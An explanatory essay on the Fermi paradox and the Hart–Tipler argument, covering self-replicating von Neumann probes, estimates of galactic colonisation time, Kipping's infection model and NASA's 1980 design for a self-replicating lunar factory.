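# Why no extraterrestrial artificial intelligence has colonised Earth, and whether capable self-replicating AI is impossible

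## The question and the argument behind it

The Milky Way is more than ten billion years old and the Earth about four and a half billion, so a technological civilisation around another star could easily have started many millions of years before ours. It could have launched self-replicating probes, which travel to another star, build copies of themselves from local material and send the copies on. Many writers call them von Neumann probes, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the theory of self-copying machines. A single launch could in principle put a probe at every star in the Galaxy within a fraction of the Galaxy's age. Yet nobody has found such a probe, and no visitor from elsewhere has settled on Earth. One proposed explanation is that the probes never existed, because no civilisation, however old, can build an artificial intelligence good enough to run them.

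### From a lunch table to Fact A

The puzzle is usually named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who raised it over lunch at Los Alamos, probably in the summer of 1950. Jones, in *Where Is Everybody?*, gathered letters from the three colleagues at the table. Each remembered slightly different words, and two recalled that everyone somehow knew he meant extraterrestrials. Herbert York, who remembered the most, recalled that Fermi estimated the chances of earthlike planets, of life and of lasting high technology, and concluded that visitors should have come long ago and many times over. In York's account, Fermi then suggested that they had not come because interstellar flight might be impossible or never worth the effort, or because civilisations might not last long enough. York told Jones to discount this part because his memory of it was hazy. None of the three accounts has Fermi inferring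 that extraterrestrials do not exist, and none mentions self-replicating machines.

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, began with an observation he called Fact A: "There are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now." He thought this was so obvious that astronomers had failed to treat it as data. Fact A allows for past visitors who left, but not for any who stayed. Hart reasoned that if there were intelligent beings elsewhere in the Galaxy, they would eventually have achieved space travel and colonised it, as humans colonised the Earth. Since they are not here, he concluded that they do not exist.

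Hart then considered other explanations for Fact A. One was that interstellar travel is physically infeasible. He argued that a nuclear-powered ship cruising at a tenth of the speed of light would need to set out with about nine times its own weight in fuel, which he thought modest. Another was that nobody has had time to get here. He estimated that crossing the Galaxy would take under two million years, so this would require the first starfaring species to have arisen at almost the same time as ours. A third was that visitors came long ago, but this leaves unexplained why no one else came later and stayed. He noted that people who believe UFOs are alien craft are denying Fact A rather than explaining it.

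Most explanations appeal to how aliens behave, such as that they prefer contemplation, blow themselves up, or keep the Earth as a nature reserve. Hart's objection, the most durable part of his paper, is that such an explanation must hold for every species at all times. A taste for contemplation might explain why the inhabitants of some planet of Vega stayed at home in 600,000 BC, but not why their descendants also stayed at home for thousands of years afterwards, or why every other species in the Galaxy did the same. According to a 2026 survey on Centauri Dreams, a website on interstellar flight, the writer David Brin named the underlying idea the principle of non-exclusiveness. It holds that alien species will not all behave alike, and that only one of them needs to send out ships or probes for some to reach Earth.

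The strength of the objection depends on how many civilisations there were. It would be astonishing if ten thousand species had all independently stayed away, but not if only three had. Hart himself allowed for a few that destroyed themselves or had no interest in travel. The objection also does not apply to a cause that all civilisations share. If the laws of nature ruled out a machine needed for colonisation, no civilisation could ever build it, whatever its wishes.

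### Tipler's machine

Hart's travellers were living settlers who would sleep through the voyage, live for thousands of years, or raise new generations on the way. His paper mentions robots only in passing, as a possible crew. The mathematical physicist Frank Tipler replaced the settlers with machines, which made the argument depend on artificial intelligence. Ornstein (1982), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, described the change as a way to avoid the cost and fragility of humanoid colonisers.

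Tipler based his argument on the absence of self-reproducing machines, an idea others had already proposed. J. D. Bernal proposed self-reproducing spacecraft in 1929, and in 1974 Michael Arbib suggested sending such machines out in an expanding sphere to make contact with other species, according to *More Recent Developments*, a chapter of Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin's history of self-replicators.

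Tipler published the paper in English in 1980 and in Catalan as *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (Tipler, 1981). He starts from a species that wants to communicate across interstellar distances by radio, and he assumes that human development is typical (the principle of mediocrity). At this stage he credits the species only with technology that humans already had. It therefore has rockets at least as good as ours, and it also has good computers, since searching the sky for signals takes a lot of data processing.

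Tipler also assumes that the species has a self-replicating universal constructor of roughly human intelligence, which humans did not have but were spending heavily to develop. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* quotes the English wording of the forecast as "such a machine should be developed within a century, according to the experts". A universal constructor, as von Neumann conceived it, can build any machine, including itself, from a description and a supply of parts. Von Neumann had shown that this is possible in theory, and Tipler gave human beings as a working example, since they are universal constructors specialised for the surface of the Earth.

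A self-replicating probe would need intelligence to work without help. With the rockets Tipler had in mind, it would travel for ten thousand years or more and have to repair itself along the way. On arrival, it would have to find the right materials among unsurveyed asteroids, rebuild its rocket engines and launch copies of itself. It could then turn to research or construction, though radio advice would take years to arrive. Tipler took human-level intelligence as the standard for all this. If a less intelligent machine would be enough, a proof that human-level AI is impossible would do less to explain why no probes have colonised Earth.

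Tipler wrote that computers, rather than propulsion, keep humanity from starting to colonise the Galaxy immediately. Given the constructor, three slow probes would make total failure very unlikely, at a cost of about three billion dollars, a tenth of the Apollo programme. The copies would cost the makers nothing and would fill the Galaxy in under 300 million years. He argued that almost any reason to send radio signals is also a reason to send a probe, and that with a probe the senders do not have to guess what frequency the other side is listening on. He considered that a species might fear losing control of its machines, but replied that it could build the controls so deeply into the program that a copy without them would not work.

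Early critics doubted that machines could be intelligent. In a letter in *The New York Review of Books* in December 1986, Tipler complained that his reviewer Martin Gardner considered intelligent machines a fantasy. He pointed to the rate of computer development at the time, and added that humans are themselves intelligent machines, made of organic molecules. The first argument is a forecast, and its date has slipped. His original forecast of a century runs to about 2080, but in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, Tipler (2007) still expected human-level programs "within a century or so".

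Tipler also turned the absence of probes into a number. Let *p* be the probability that a given star system produces a communicating civilisation within about five billion years. Following the Drake equation, the standard way of breaking that chance into factors, he wrote

*p* = *f*ₚ × *n*ₑ × *f*ₗ × *f*ᵢ × *f*꜀

where *f*ₚ is the chance that the star has planets, *n*ₑ the number of habitable ones, *f*ₗ the chance that life begins on such a planet, *f*ᵢ the chance that it becomes intelligent, and *f*꜀ the chance that the intelligent species attempts interstellar communication. If any of the *N* sufficiently old stars in the Galaxy had produced such a species, its probes would be here. None are, so *p* is at most about 1/*N*. With *N* around 10¹¹, *f*ₚ at 0.1 and *n*ₑ at 1, the last three factors together come to no more than 10⁻¹⁰.

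That bound on *p* depends on the chance that a communicating species can build a working probe, but the formula has no factor for it. Tipler in effect set that chance to one and attributed the absence of probes entirely to biology and conduct. If the chance were zero, the absence of probes would put no limit on *p*.

He had a fallback argument for civilisations that lose interest or destroy themselves before they build the constructor. On his timetable they would communicate for at most a century, so even at a generous birth rate of one every ten years, the Galaxy would hold about ten of them at any moment, and we would still be nearly alone. This fallback does not cover civilisations that survive but cannot build the constructor. If each lasted ten million years, the same birth rate would give a million of them at any moment, and the argument would depend entirely on Hart's living settlers.

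### The argument as five premises

The machine version of the Hart–Tipler argument, the inference from the absence of visitors or their probes to the absence of other technological civilisations, comes down to this:

1. Civilisations arose earlier than ours and within reach of Earth.
2. Machines can copy themselves from raw materials.
3. Somebody can build capable AI, meaning a machine able to run a replicating interstellar mission without its makers, whether or not it is conscious.
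4. The spread, once begun, continues until it reaches Earth.
5. At least one sender, or its AI, wants it to.

If all five premises hold, the machines should be here. Without self-copying, a civilisation can send only as many probes as it is willing to build. A replicator without capable AI fails at the first unfamiliar asteroid. If the copies degrade, the probes may die out on the way, and a civilisation capable of all this may still choose not to send them. So anyone who answers Fermi's question denies at least one premise, or denies that we would have noticed the machines. Hart and Tipler both deny that anyone arose before us.

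Caleb Scharf, writing on Scientific American's blog network, thought the two simplest answers were that nobody ever produced such machines and that our searches have missed them. He also speculated that only things built the way biology is built may be able to copy and repair themselves robustly, and that "nuts and bolts, silicon and electrons" cannot. This would still leave open whether machines can think.

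Even if capable AI is impossible, that does not explain why living crews such as Hart's settlers have stayed at home, since they reproduce and think for themselves. Scharf's post contains one possible reason. He and his colleagues had argued that worlds worth settling may lie in clumps, with the Earth by bad luck in an empty stretch between them. This would not affect machines that need only minerals. Combining the two explanations would account for the absence of both settlers and machines, but both would have to be true.

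In *There Is No Fermi Paradox*, Freitas (1985) called the argument formally invalid, because it needs modal operators (the logic of "must" and "might") that ordinary propositional logic lacks. He also held that the observational record did not support it. He was not sceptical about the machines themselves, and in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (1980) he had sketched the engineering of one that would produce a new generation roughly every thousand years. Treating the premises as probabilities answers the formal objection, but it quickly weakens the conclusion. Someone who gives each of the five premises an independent 80 per cent chance should put the probability that the machines are here at only about one third.

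Tipler also uses the principle of mediocrity oddly. He assumes that humans are typical to argue that other technological species would have computers, yet concludes that humans are alone. Centauri Dreams reports that Carl Sagan and William Newman called this solipsistic in 1983. The two claims are consistent, because how often technological species evolve is separate from what they go on to build. But Tipler's argument requires human technology to be typical and human evolution to be very rare, and the absence of visitors does not by itself justify treating the two differently.

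Robin Hanson's broader term for the obstacle is the Great Filter, meaning whatever makes it very unlikely that lifeless matter will give rise to a civilisation that spreads through space. The filter could be how rarely life begins, the impossibility of some necessary machine, or civilisations' tendency to destroy themselves. If the machines are already here and we have missed them, our failure to detect them is not evidence of a filter.

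### Three observations that go under one name

"They are not here" can mean that nobody has taken over the Earth, that nobody has found a probe in the Solar System, or that astronomers see no large-scale engineering in the sky. How much each matters depends on what the machines do. A scouting probe uses a little asteroid material to copy itself, surveys the system and reports home, and it may never touch a planet. A converting machine turns planets and asteroids to its own use. The same hardware could do either job. Tipler's constructor, for example, might only explore, or it might turn asteroids into space habitats and populate them from synthesised egg cells.

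Hart's argument uses only the state of the Earth. Fact A is the most secure of the three observations, and it counts against settlers and converting machines that would have had a use for this planet. But it is compatible with a quiet scout on the Moon or among the asteroids.

Tipler in 1980 needed the stronger claim that there are no probes anywhere in the Solar System. He argued that machines arriving when the Earth had only single-celled life would have had no reason to hide, and that the asteroid belt should by now be full of their debris. He knew this was not conclusive, and conceded that sufficiently advanced beings could stay undetectable if they wished. He proposed looking for their waste heat as an excess of infrared from the asteroid belt, though he noted that the belt is an infrared source anyway. In one statement of the argument, he printed a question mark after the word "fact".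 He was firmer in a shorter piece in *Physics Today*, where, in Ornstein's paraphrase, he argued that the Galaxy would be so full of these machines that we could not have missed them.

In his 2007 restatement, Tipler extends the argument to other galaxies. He expects expanding life to take apart asteroids, then giant planets, then stars, until an occupied galaxy starts to disappear, and he points out that nobody has observed a galaxy in that condition. This extension applies only to machines that convert matter on the largest scale, because a galaxy with a scouting probe at every star would look ordinary from Earth.

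## How long self-replicating probes would need to fill the galaxy

The Hart–Tipler argument works only if the machines had time to reach Earth. That time depends on how fast they fly, how far they travel between stops, and how long they spend building copies at each stop.

### The speed of the front

Suppose a probe flies a distance *h* to a new star at speed *v*, then spends a time *T* mining and building before its copies leave. The edge of the explored region, the front, moves outward by *h* in each cycle of flight and building, so

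front speed = *h* / (*h*/*v* + *T*)

If probes travel ten light-years at a time at a tenth of the speed of light, and spend 1,000 years building at each stop, each flight lasts 100 years and each full cycle 1,100. The front then advances at about 0.009 of the speed of light. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so crossing it takes 10,000 hops, or 11 million years, about a thousandth of the Galaxy's age. Real probes would zigzag from star to star, but even a path 50% longer would take under 17 million years.

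In this example the probes spend ten years building for every year in flight, so flying faster barely helps. The crossing would still take about 10 million years at nearly the speed of light, whereas cutting the building time to 100 years would reduce it to 2 million.

Slow probes would spend most of their time in flight. Voyager 1 is leaving the Solar System at about 17 kilometres a second, less than 0.00006 of the speed of light, and would need about 176,000 years to cover ten light-years. A thousand years of building at each stop would add little to the total, and probes at this speed would take roughly 1.8 billion years to cross the Galaxy. In that time the stars would circle the Galaxy about eight times, and their drift past one another would help to spread the probes.

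Both times are shorter than the age of the Galaxy, but the shorter one supports the argument much better. Hart dismissed lack of time as an explanation because he estimated that a crossing would take at most a five-thousandth of the Galaxy's age. A crossing of 11 million years would take about one 900th of that age, and it would still be a remarkable coincidence if the first two starfaring species had arisen so close together. At Voyager's speed, a crossing would take nearly a fifth of the Galaxy's age, so it would not be very surprising if nobody had launched probes early enough.

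Distance, rather than the supply of probes, limits how quickly probes could fill the Galaxy. If every probe makes one copy and both travel on, the number doubles each generation and reaches about 275 billion after 38 generations, roughly one for each star in the Galaxy. At 1,100 years a generation this would take 42,000 years, but 38 hops of ten light-years reach no further than 380 light-years. Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, counts about 15,000 stars within 100 light-years of Earth, which at the same density puts fewer than a million within 380. From about the sixteenth generation, doubling would produce more probes than there are stars within reach, and only the probes near the front would have new stars to visit.

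If probes cannot copy themselves, their number strongly affects how long exploration takes. Rasmus Bjørk simulated eight such probes, each carrying eight smaller ones, that flew at a tenth of the speed of light. They took 292 million years to explore about 4 per cent of the Galaxy, according to Nicholson and Forgan's *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013).

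### The published estimates

Hart estimated that humans setting out from the Sun at a tenth of the speed of light would take 650,000 years to visit most of the Galaxy, which is among the shortest estimates. The first expeditions go to the 100 nearest stars, all within about 20 light-years, and each colony then sends out its own. The estimate assumes that colonies do this without delay. If each colony waits about as long as a voyage lasts, the total roughly doubles. After a voyage of 20 light-years, the wait would be 200 years, which seems short for building a shipyard on an empty world.

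Tipler's limit of 300 million years allows for much slower machines. The front of the expansion has to average about 100 kilometres a second, including stops, to cross 100,000 light-years in that time. This is about six times Voyager's speed and fits his assumption that a single voyage would last ten thousand years or more.

Eric Jones, who later gathered recollections of Fermi's lunch, treated the question as one of migration and population growth. His work, which includes *Estimates of expansion time scales*, used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs a process many times with random numbers in place of unpredictable events. In the late 1970s he estimated that ships cruising at a tenth of the speed of light would fill the Galaxy in 10 to 20 million years. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) cites Hart, Tipler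 and Jones for a range of 4 million to 300 million years, though Hart's own figure is below 4 million.

Nicholson and Forgan simulated self-replicating probes exploring a box of up to 200,000 stars. The probes' engines could reach only 0.00003 of the speed of light. A probe collected material from the thin gas between the stars and built its copy in flight, so it never had to stop to mine. Each probe also had constantly updated data on where all the others were heading. Flying under their own power to the nearest unvisited star, the probes covered the largest box in 5 to 10 million years, compared with about 10 billion years for a single probe that could not copy itself. When they instead swung around each star to pick up speed from its motion, as spacecraft do around planets, the time fell to about a million years.

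The probes spent much of that time reaching the last 1 per cent of the stars. A probe could reserve a distant star and prevent a much closer probe from going there. The two researchers regard this as a flaw in their simple rules for choosing targets and think better programming could remove it.

They extrapolated roughly, by their own description, from these boxes to the whole Galaxy and got about 100 million years with powered flight and 10 million with slingshots. The powered figure cannot be right, because at 0.00003 of the speed of light even a straight flight across the Galaxy would take more than three billion years. The slingshot figure is possible but optimistic, because it requires an average speed of about a hundredth of the speed of light, the maximum they give for slingshots, and includes no time for building probes.

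Barlow also reached about 10 million years, but from different assumptions. His probes fly at a hundredth of the speed of light in hops of up to 100 light-years and build for 1,000 years at each stop. They are ten times slower than the probes in the worked example, but their hops are ten times longer, so the front moves at exactly the same speed. Unlike the probes in that example, Barlow's spend most of their time in flight, and they cross the Galaxy in about 1,000 generations instead of 10,000.

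If many civilisations send probes, none of them has to cross the whole Galaxy to reach Earth. Barlow supposes that civilisations start at random places in the Galaxy, one every *τ* years on average, and that each explores for *L* years before it or its probes cease activity. The average number of civilisations whose probes have reached a typical place is then about

*M* = *L*³*w*² / (3*τR*²)

where *w* is the speed of the front in light-years per year and *R* is the radius of the Galaxy, 50,000 light-years. With a new civilisation every thousand years and a front moving at a hundredth of the speed of light, *M* reaches one when *L* is about 420,000 years. A lone civilisation would have to keep its probes going for something like ten million.

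Although ten million years is a short time in the life of a galaxy, it is a very long time for a society to last. In Barlow's scheme, the nearest colonies ask Earth every century whether to continue, and the project ends after a thousand years without a positive answer. The probes would therefore finish only if their makers survived and stayed interested for about ten million years, though probes that needed no permission could continue without them.

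### Newman and Sagan's slow diffusion

The main challenge to these short times came from William Newman and Carl Sagan's *Galactic Civilizations* (1978), which describes settlement as a population diffusing outward as its worlds fill up. They borrowed their equations from population biology, soil science and the physics of blast waves. Emigration in their model depends on how crowded a place is, and no population can exceed what its environment will support. They worked out one version with no population growth and another in which each planet's population grows until the planet is full.

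In a growth model of this kind, the front moves at a speed proportional to √(*rD*), where *r* is the growth rate on a thinly settled world and *D* measures how readily a crowded population disperses. If *D* stays the same, cutting the growth rate to a hundredth of its value slows the front to a tenth of its speed. A ship may need only a century to reach the next star, but a slow-growing colony has no reason to send one for a very long time. Nautilus, the science magazine, attributes the slow front to assumed growth rates so low that a civilisation rarely needs another star.

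Frank Drake, after whom the Drake equation is named, reported that settling the Galaxy in this model would take about as long as the Galaxy has existed. If each hop is ten light-years, the settlers would pause for about a million years at every star. Population growth of 0.001% a year would produce a pause that long, since 10,000 settlers would take a million years to become about 220 million.

Newman and Sagan also argued that a civilisation that expands fast will not last long. A calculation by Colin McInnes, which Wiley describes, gives this some support. McInnes imagined a population that grows by 1 per cent a year and keeps its density constant by spreading out. After about 8,000 years it fills a sphere 300 light-years in radius, and the edge of that sphere has to move at the speed of light. From then on the population must either grow more slowly or become increasingly crowded until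 it collapses.

So rapid growth cannot go on for ever, but that does not mean growth must be as slow as Newman and Sagan need. Their rate would also have to hold in every colony for millions of years, and Hart's objection to explanations based on alien behaviour applies here too. A few colonies that grew faster than the rest would send out more ships and come to dominate the expansion front. Wiley makes a similar point from human history, in which expanding societies displaced those that stayed put.

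A more direct reply is that the spread of probes does not depend on population pressure. Wiley distinguishes purposeful exploration from population diffusion, and Barlow's scheme is an example of exploration. Its "colonies" have no inhabitants, and each early one sends out between 1,000 and 10,000 probes once its factory is ready, however empty the surrounding system still is. Wiley adds that if a civilisation's members became computer programs, they could travel in the same ships as the explorers, and settlement would keep pace with exploration.

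This reply requires capable AI. If nobody can build it, Newman and Sagan's pace for living settlers makes an unvisited Earth much easier to explain than Hart's does.

### Reaching other galaxies

The nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is about 2.5 million light-years away. A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would get there in 25 million years, little more than twice the time the worked example gives for crossing the Milky Way. At Voyager's speed, crossing that distance would take more than 40 billion years, about three times the age of the universe, so slow probes could fill their own galaxy and never leave it.

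Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg worked out the energy needed for fast launches to other galaxies in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013). An account of a talk by Armstrong, *Dyson Spheres, Von Neumann Probes, and Fermi Paradox* (2012), describes how a civilisation not much more advanced than ours could carry out such launches. It would build a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures most of its star's light, and use the energy to build and launch trillions of self-replicating probes towards all the galaxies in the observable universe. Armstrong thought the civilisation could complete the project within 10,000 years, perhaps much faster.

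By a rough calculation, the sphere would supply more than enough energy once it exists. A one-tonne probe moving at half the speed of light carries about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ joules, and the Sun radiates 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second. At perfect efficiency, and ignoring the fuel for braking, ten hours of the Sun's output would launch a trillion probes, which together would weigh about as much as an asteroid ten kilometres across. Building the collectors and the probes is the harder task, because the civilisation would already need self-replicating machines or something close to them. The probes also could not reach every galaxy we can see, because the expansion of space carries the most distant ones away too fast.

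### Kipping's infection model

Such launches would also have to start early enough for the probes to have arrived by now. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, the astronomer David Kipping (2026) calculated how rare such launches must have been if most of the universe is still untouched. He uses "infected" in a purely mathematical sense for a galaxy that some self-propagating technology, such as von Neumann probes, has transformed so that observers like us no longer arise there.

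The model has three parameters:

- the spawn rate *λ*, which is how often a galaxy starts an infection of its own, per billion years;
- the speed *u* at which the infection spreads outward through space;
- the start time *t_start*, counted from the Big Bang, before which no infection can begin.

The fraction of galaxies infected by time *t* is

*f* = 1 − exp(−*X_self* − *X_wave*)

Here *X_self* is the expected number of infections that a galaxy has started by itself, which is the spawn rate multiplied by the time available:

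*X_self* = *λ*(*t* − *t_start*)

*X_wave* is the expected number of infections started elsewhere that have had time to arrive:

*X_wave* = (4π/3) *λ* *n_G* ∫ *χ*(*t*′)³ d*t*′

The distance *χ*(*t*′) is how far an infection that began at time *t*′ has spread by time *t*. Kipping finds it by adding up *u* d*t*/*a*(*t*) over the journey, where *a*(*t*) is the scale factor, the size of the universe relative to its size today. Dividing by the scale factor accounts for the expansion of space. Multiplying *χ*³ by 4π/3 gives the volume from which an infection could have arrived, and multiplying that by *n_G*, the density of galaxies, gives the number of galaxies in it. Kipping assumes one galaxy per 100 cubic megaparsecs (a megaparsec is about 3.3 million light-years). The integral sums over all possible starting times from *t_start* to *t*.

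If infections begin independently and at random, the chance of a galaxy remaining uninfected is exp(−*X_self* − *X_wave*). The infected fraction, *f*, is one minus this chance, and it reaches half when the expected numbers *X_self* and *X_wave* add up to about 0.69.

Kipping chose two start times. The cautious one is 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang. The star Kepler-444 is about 11 billion years old and has rocky planets, so such planets existed when the universe was 2.8 billion years old. To this he added the 4.5 billion years that the Earth took to produce a technological species. The other start time is 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. He considers it more realistic because Kepler-444 is unlikely to have the oldest rocky planets and we are unlikely to be the fastest case of evolution. At the Earth's pace of evolution, a planet would have had to form at the Big Bang to meet this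 date, so it makes sense only if evolution can be faster elsewhere.

The table shows how few galaxies need to have started an infection for half of all galaxies to be infected today.

| Speed of spread | Start 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang | Start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the speed of light | 1 in 240,000 galaxies | 1 in 1 million galaxies |
| Close to the speed of light | about 1 in 240 million galaxies | 1 in 1 billion galaxies |

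The figure for fast probes with the late start follows from the formula. In the formula, *X_wave* grows with the cube of the speed, so a spread ten times faster needs a thousandth as many starting points. At about 100 billion stars per galaxy, the slow spread with the early start requires one launch per 10¹⁷ stars, and the fast spread requires one per 10²⁰. The choice of start time changes these figures by a factor of only about four, so the doubts about the early date matter much less than the speed.

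At the halfway point, almost every infected galaxy was infected from outside. With the slow spread and the early start, *X_self* is about one in a million and *X_wave* accounts for nearly all the rest. So even if nobody else ever arose in the Milky Way, it would have about an even chance of escaping infection.

Kipping describes the half-filled universe as a tipping point. Ten times as many launches would raise the infected share from 50 per cent to 99.9 per cent, while a tenth as many would lower it to about 7 per cent. Estimates of how often technological life arises differ by far more than a factor of a hundred, so the universe would be half-filled only if the launch rate fell within a fairly narrow range. Our existence in an untouched galaxy is weaker evidence than it may seem, because observers like us could not arise in an infected one.

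Kipping's model leaves out a lot. It assumes that galaxies are spread evenly through space and that each is fully infected as soon as a front reaches it. The second assumption is reasonable if the probes cross a galaxy in ten million years, but not if they take two billion. The spawn rate stays constant after the start time, although the rate of star formation changes over time. All infections spread at the same speed, and none dies out, competes with another or leaves gaps. The expanding-civilisation models of Jay Olson and of Robin Hanson and colleagues include some of these complications.

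Kipping says he made these omissions deliberately, because each added parameter makes it harder to see what drives the result and gives critics another assumption to attack. He cites Hanson's model, which some readers dismiss entirely because it depends on a disputed theory of how evolution proceeds. He wants a simple baseline that others can build on, and points out that researchers have worked on Tipler's equally simple argument for decades. This defence is convincing for his treatment of the spread, because a modest delay or a few gaps would change the required number of launches without making it large.

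It does less to justify the single number *λ*. Like Tipler's formula, *λ* has no separate factor for the chance that a civilisation can build the machines. In a comment on Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), a reader objects that nobody knows whether a probe made from real materials could survive the voyage and keep copying itself accurately. Kipping's limit of one in 10¹⁷ stars therefore applies to launches, and the number of civilisations could be far higher.

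## Whether a machine can build a copy of itself from raw materials

Estimates of how fast probes could fill the Galaxy assume that a probe can turn rock into another working probe. Von Neumann proved that self-copying is possible in theory, but not that a real machine could do it on an asteroid without deliveries from home. Engineers' designs so far would still need a few per cent of the machine's mass, or a good deal more, to be delivered.

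### Von Neumann's design

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), NASA's record of a 1980 summer study, lists the traditional arguments that machines cannot reproduce. One is that a machine can only make things simpler than itself. An assembly line makes cars, for example, but cars cannot make an assembly line. Another is that a machine needs a complete description of itself to build a copy. Because the description is part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on forever.

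Von Neumann's design escapes both objections. It has four parts:

- a constructor, which builds any machine from a description and a supply of components;
- a copier, which duplicates a description without acting on it;
- a controller, which sets the other two to work in the right order;
- a description of the constructor, the copier and the controller.

The controller first gives the description to the constructor, which follows its instructions to build a second constructor, copier and controller. The new machine has no description yet, so it cannot build anything. The controller then gives the same description to the copier, which duplicates it mark by mark. Finally, the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and switches it on.

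The machine uses the description twice, once as instructions and once as data. The copier duplicates the description as a string of marks, without interpreting it, so the description does not have to describe itself, which would lead to an endless regress. If the machine used the description only as instructions, its offspring would have no copy of it and could not reproduce. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, compares the machine's parts with those of a living cell, in which ribosomes build proteins from genetic instructions and separate enzymes copy the DNA.

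Von Neumann knew there were simpler ways for something to copy itself. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a university lecture, he wanted a machine that could evolve. A changed description produces a changed machine, and the copier passes the change on, so copying errors can accumulate over generations. The constructor can also make things other than itself. *From Idea to Reality*, another chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, uses the term maker-replicator for such a machine. A probe would have to be one, since it would have to build engines and mining equipment as well as more constructors.

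Von Neumann informally described one version of the machine, which moves about in a sea of spare parts, picks one up, checks it against its tape, throws it back if it is the wrong one, and joins the right ones together. He gave a rigorous proof for a second version, which exists in an endless grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its present state and those of its four neighbours. Von Neumann designed a pattern of squares that extends an arm into a blank region and sets the states of the squares there. It can produce any pattern of inactive squares, including a copy of itself, which it then activates, so a machine can make another as complex as itself.

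The proof does not cover where the parts come from. As NASA's team acknowledged, the machine in the sea of parts is supplied with fairly advanced components. The grid has no materials, and a machine there builds by changing the states of squares. Von Neumann pointed out that the problem becomes trivial if the parts are complex enough. NASA's team gave the example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise finished.

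*Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) reports that the replicating robots engineers have built assemble their copies from prefabricated parts. An interstellar probe would have to make its parts from raw materials. Freitas and Zachary (1981) had earlier found only simple replicators that worked in highly specialised environments.

### Closure

A probe would have to carry a factory, or at least the equipment to start one, to build a copy of itself from rock. Barlow criticises the habit of imagining a self-replicating machine as something like a bacterium, a single object that moves around and divides. He expects a collection of different robots that can replicate only as a group.

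Closure is the share of such a factory's needs that it can supply itself. NASA's team distinguished three kinds. A factory has matter closure if it can obtain and shape every material and part it contains, energy closure if it can generate enough power in the right form, and information closure if it can control the whole process without outside help. A fully closed factory needs no deliveries, but it still takes in sunlight and ore, so it does not violate the laws of thermodynamics.

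If a 100-tonne factory can make 98 per cent of its own mass, each copy needs 2 tonnes of imported parts, and a stock of 20 tonnes is enough for only ten copies. The limit is the same whether the first factory builds all ten or shares the stock among its descendants. If every factory builds one copy per generation, there are seven copies after three generations, and the parts run out during the fourth.

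This would be workable for a factory on the Moon, because a rocket from Earth can bring another 20 tonnes of parts, but factories spreading from star to star could not be resupplied this way. Crossing the Galaxy in hops of ten light-years takes 10,000 generations, so even an unbranching line of these factories would use 20,000 tonnes of imported parts, or 200 times the mass of one factory. If the whole line had only 20 tonnes, each copy could use just 2 kilograms, which requires 99.998 per cent closure. A line that branched to reach every star would need far more imported parts. Interstellar probes would therefore have to make practically all their own parts.

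The last few per cent are hard because adding a machine to make a missing part also adds the parts of that machine. Ellery's *Are self replicating machines feasible* (2016) states the requirement in full: the factory has to make every component of itself and all the tools needed to make those components. NASA's team gave the condition for this process to come to an end, which is that each part must require, on average, fewer than one new part. If a design starts with 1,000 parts and each part requires *q* new ones, the total is

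1,000 × (1 + *q* + *q*² + …) = 1,000 / (1 − *q*)

The factory needs 2,000 parts when *q* is 0.5 and 10,000 when *q* is 0.9. If *q* is 1 or more, it would need infinitely many parts.

The engineers von Tiesenhausen and Darbro argued in 1980 that the list of parts and operations needed must end, because all existing machines together contain a finite number of parts, made by a finite number of operations. This is correct but not much help, since the list might include most of world industry. NASA's team admitted that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown.

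### A factory for the Moon

The team nevertheless sketched a self-replicating factory that would start from a 100-ton seed landed on the Moon, roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried. Five paving robots melt the soil into a floor of basalt slabs, and mining robots strip-mine the ground around it. A chemical plant separates the soil into useful materials, a fabrication plant casts and machines them into parts, and robots assemble the parts into machines. A canopy of solar cells covers the whole site. Unpacking takes a year, and the factory then makes its own mass in another year, using 1.7 megawatts.

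The team settled on the round figures of 100 tons and one year, then estimated whether the equipment would fit. The estimates added up to between 63 and 146 tons, with a power demand of 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, and the team called them "only crude estimates". They make the idea worth pursuing but don't show that it works.

For the supply of raw materials the team had a more careful method. The extraction ratio *R* of an element is the mass of soil that the factory must process to get enough of that element for one kilogram of finished machine:

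*R* = *O* / (*E* × *I*)

where *O* is the element's share of the finished machine, *I* its share of the soil, and *E* the fraction of it that the chemical plant recovers. Lunar soil contains about 14 parts per million of copper. At the team's assumed recovery of 93 per cent, a machine that is 1 per cent copper would need about 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. With aluminium in place of copper it would need only 0.16 kilograms, because aluminium makes up nearly 7 per cent of the soil. NASA's factory accordingly makes its wire from aluminium and insulates it with spun basalt.

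If the plant extracts all the elements from the same soil, the scarcest one relative to need determines the ratio of soil processed to machine mass. The team's own factory design uses 18 elements and reaches full materials closure at a ratio of 45, so copying 100 tons of machinery would mean processing 4,500 tons of soil. A machine with the 84 elements that American industry consumed in the 1970s, in the same proportions, would need a ratio of 2,984, or nearly 300,000 tons of soil for the same mass. In every case, 90 per cent closure requires a ratio of only 2 to 14, so most of the soil is processed to supply the last tenth.

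This calculation is more optimistic than it looks, because it assumes that the plant recovers 93 per cent of every element, even those present at a few parts per billion. It also counts only elements, not the ability to make parts from them. Lunar soil is about a fifth silicon, more than enough for computer chips, but a plant could have the silicon and still be far from able to make the chips.

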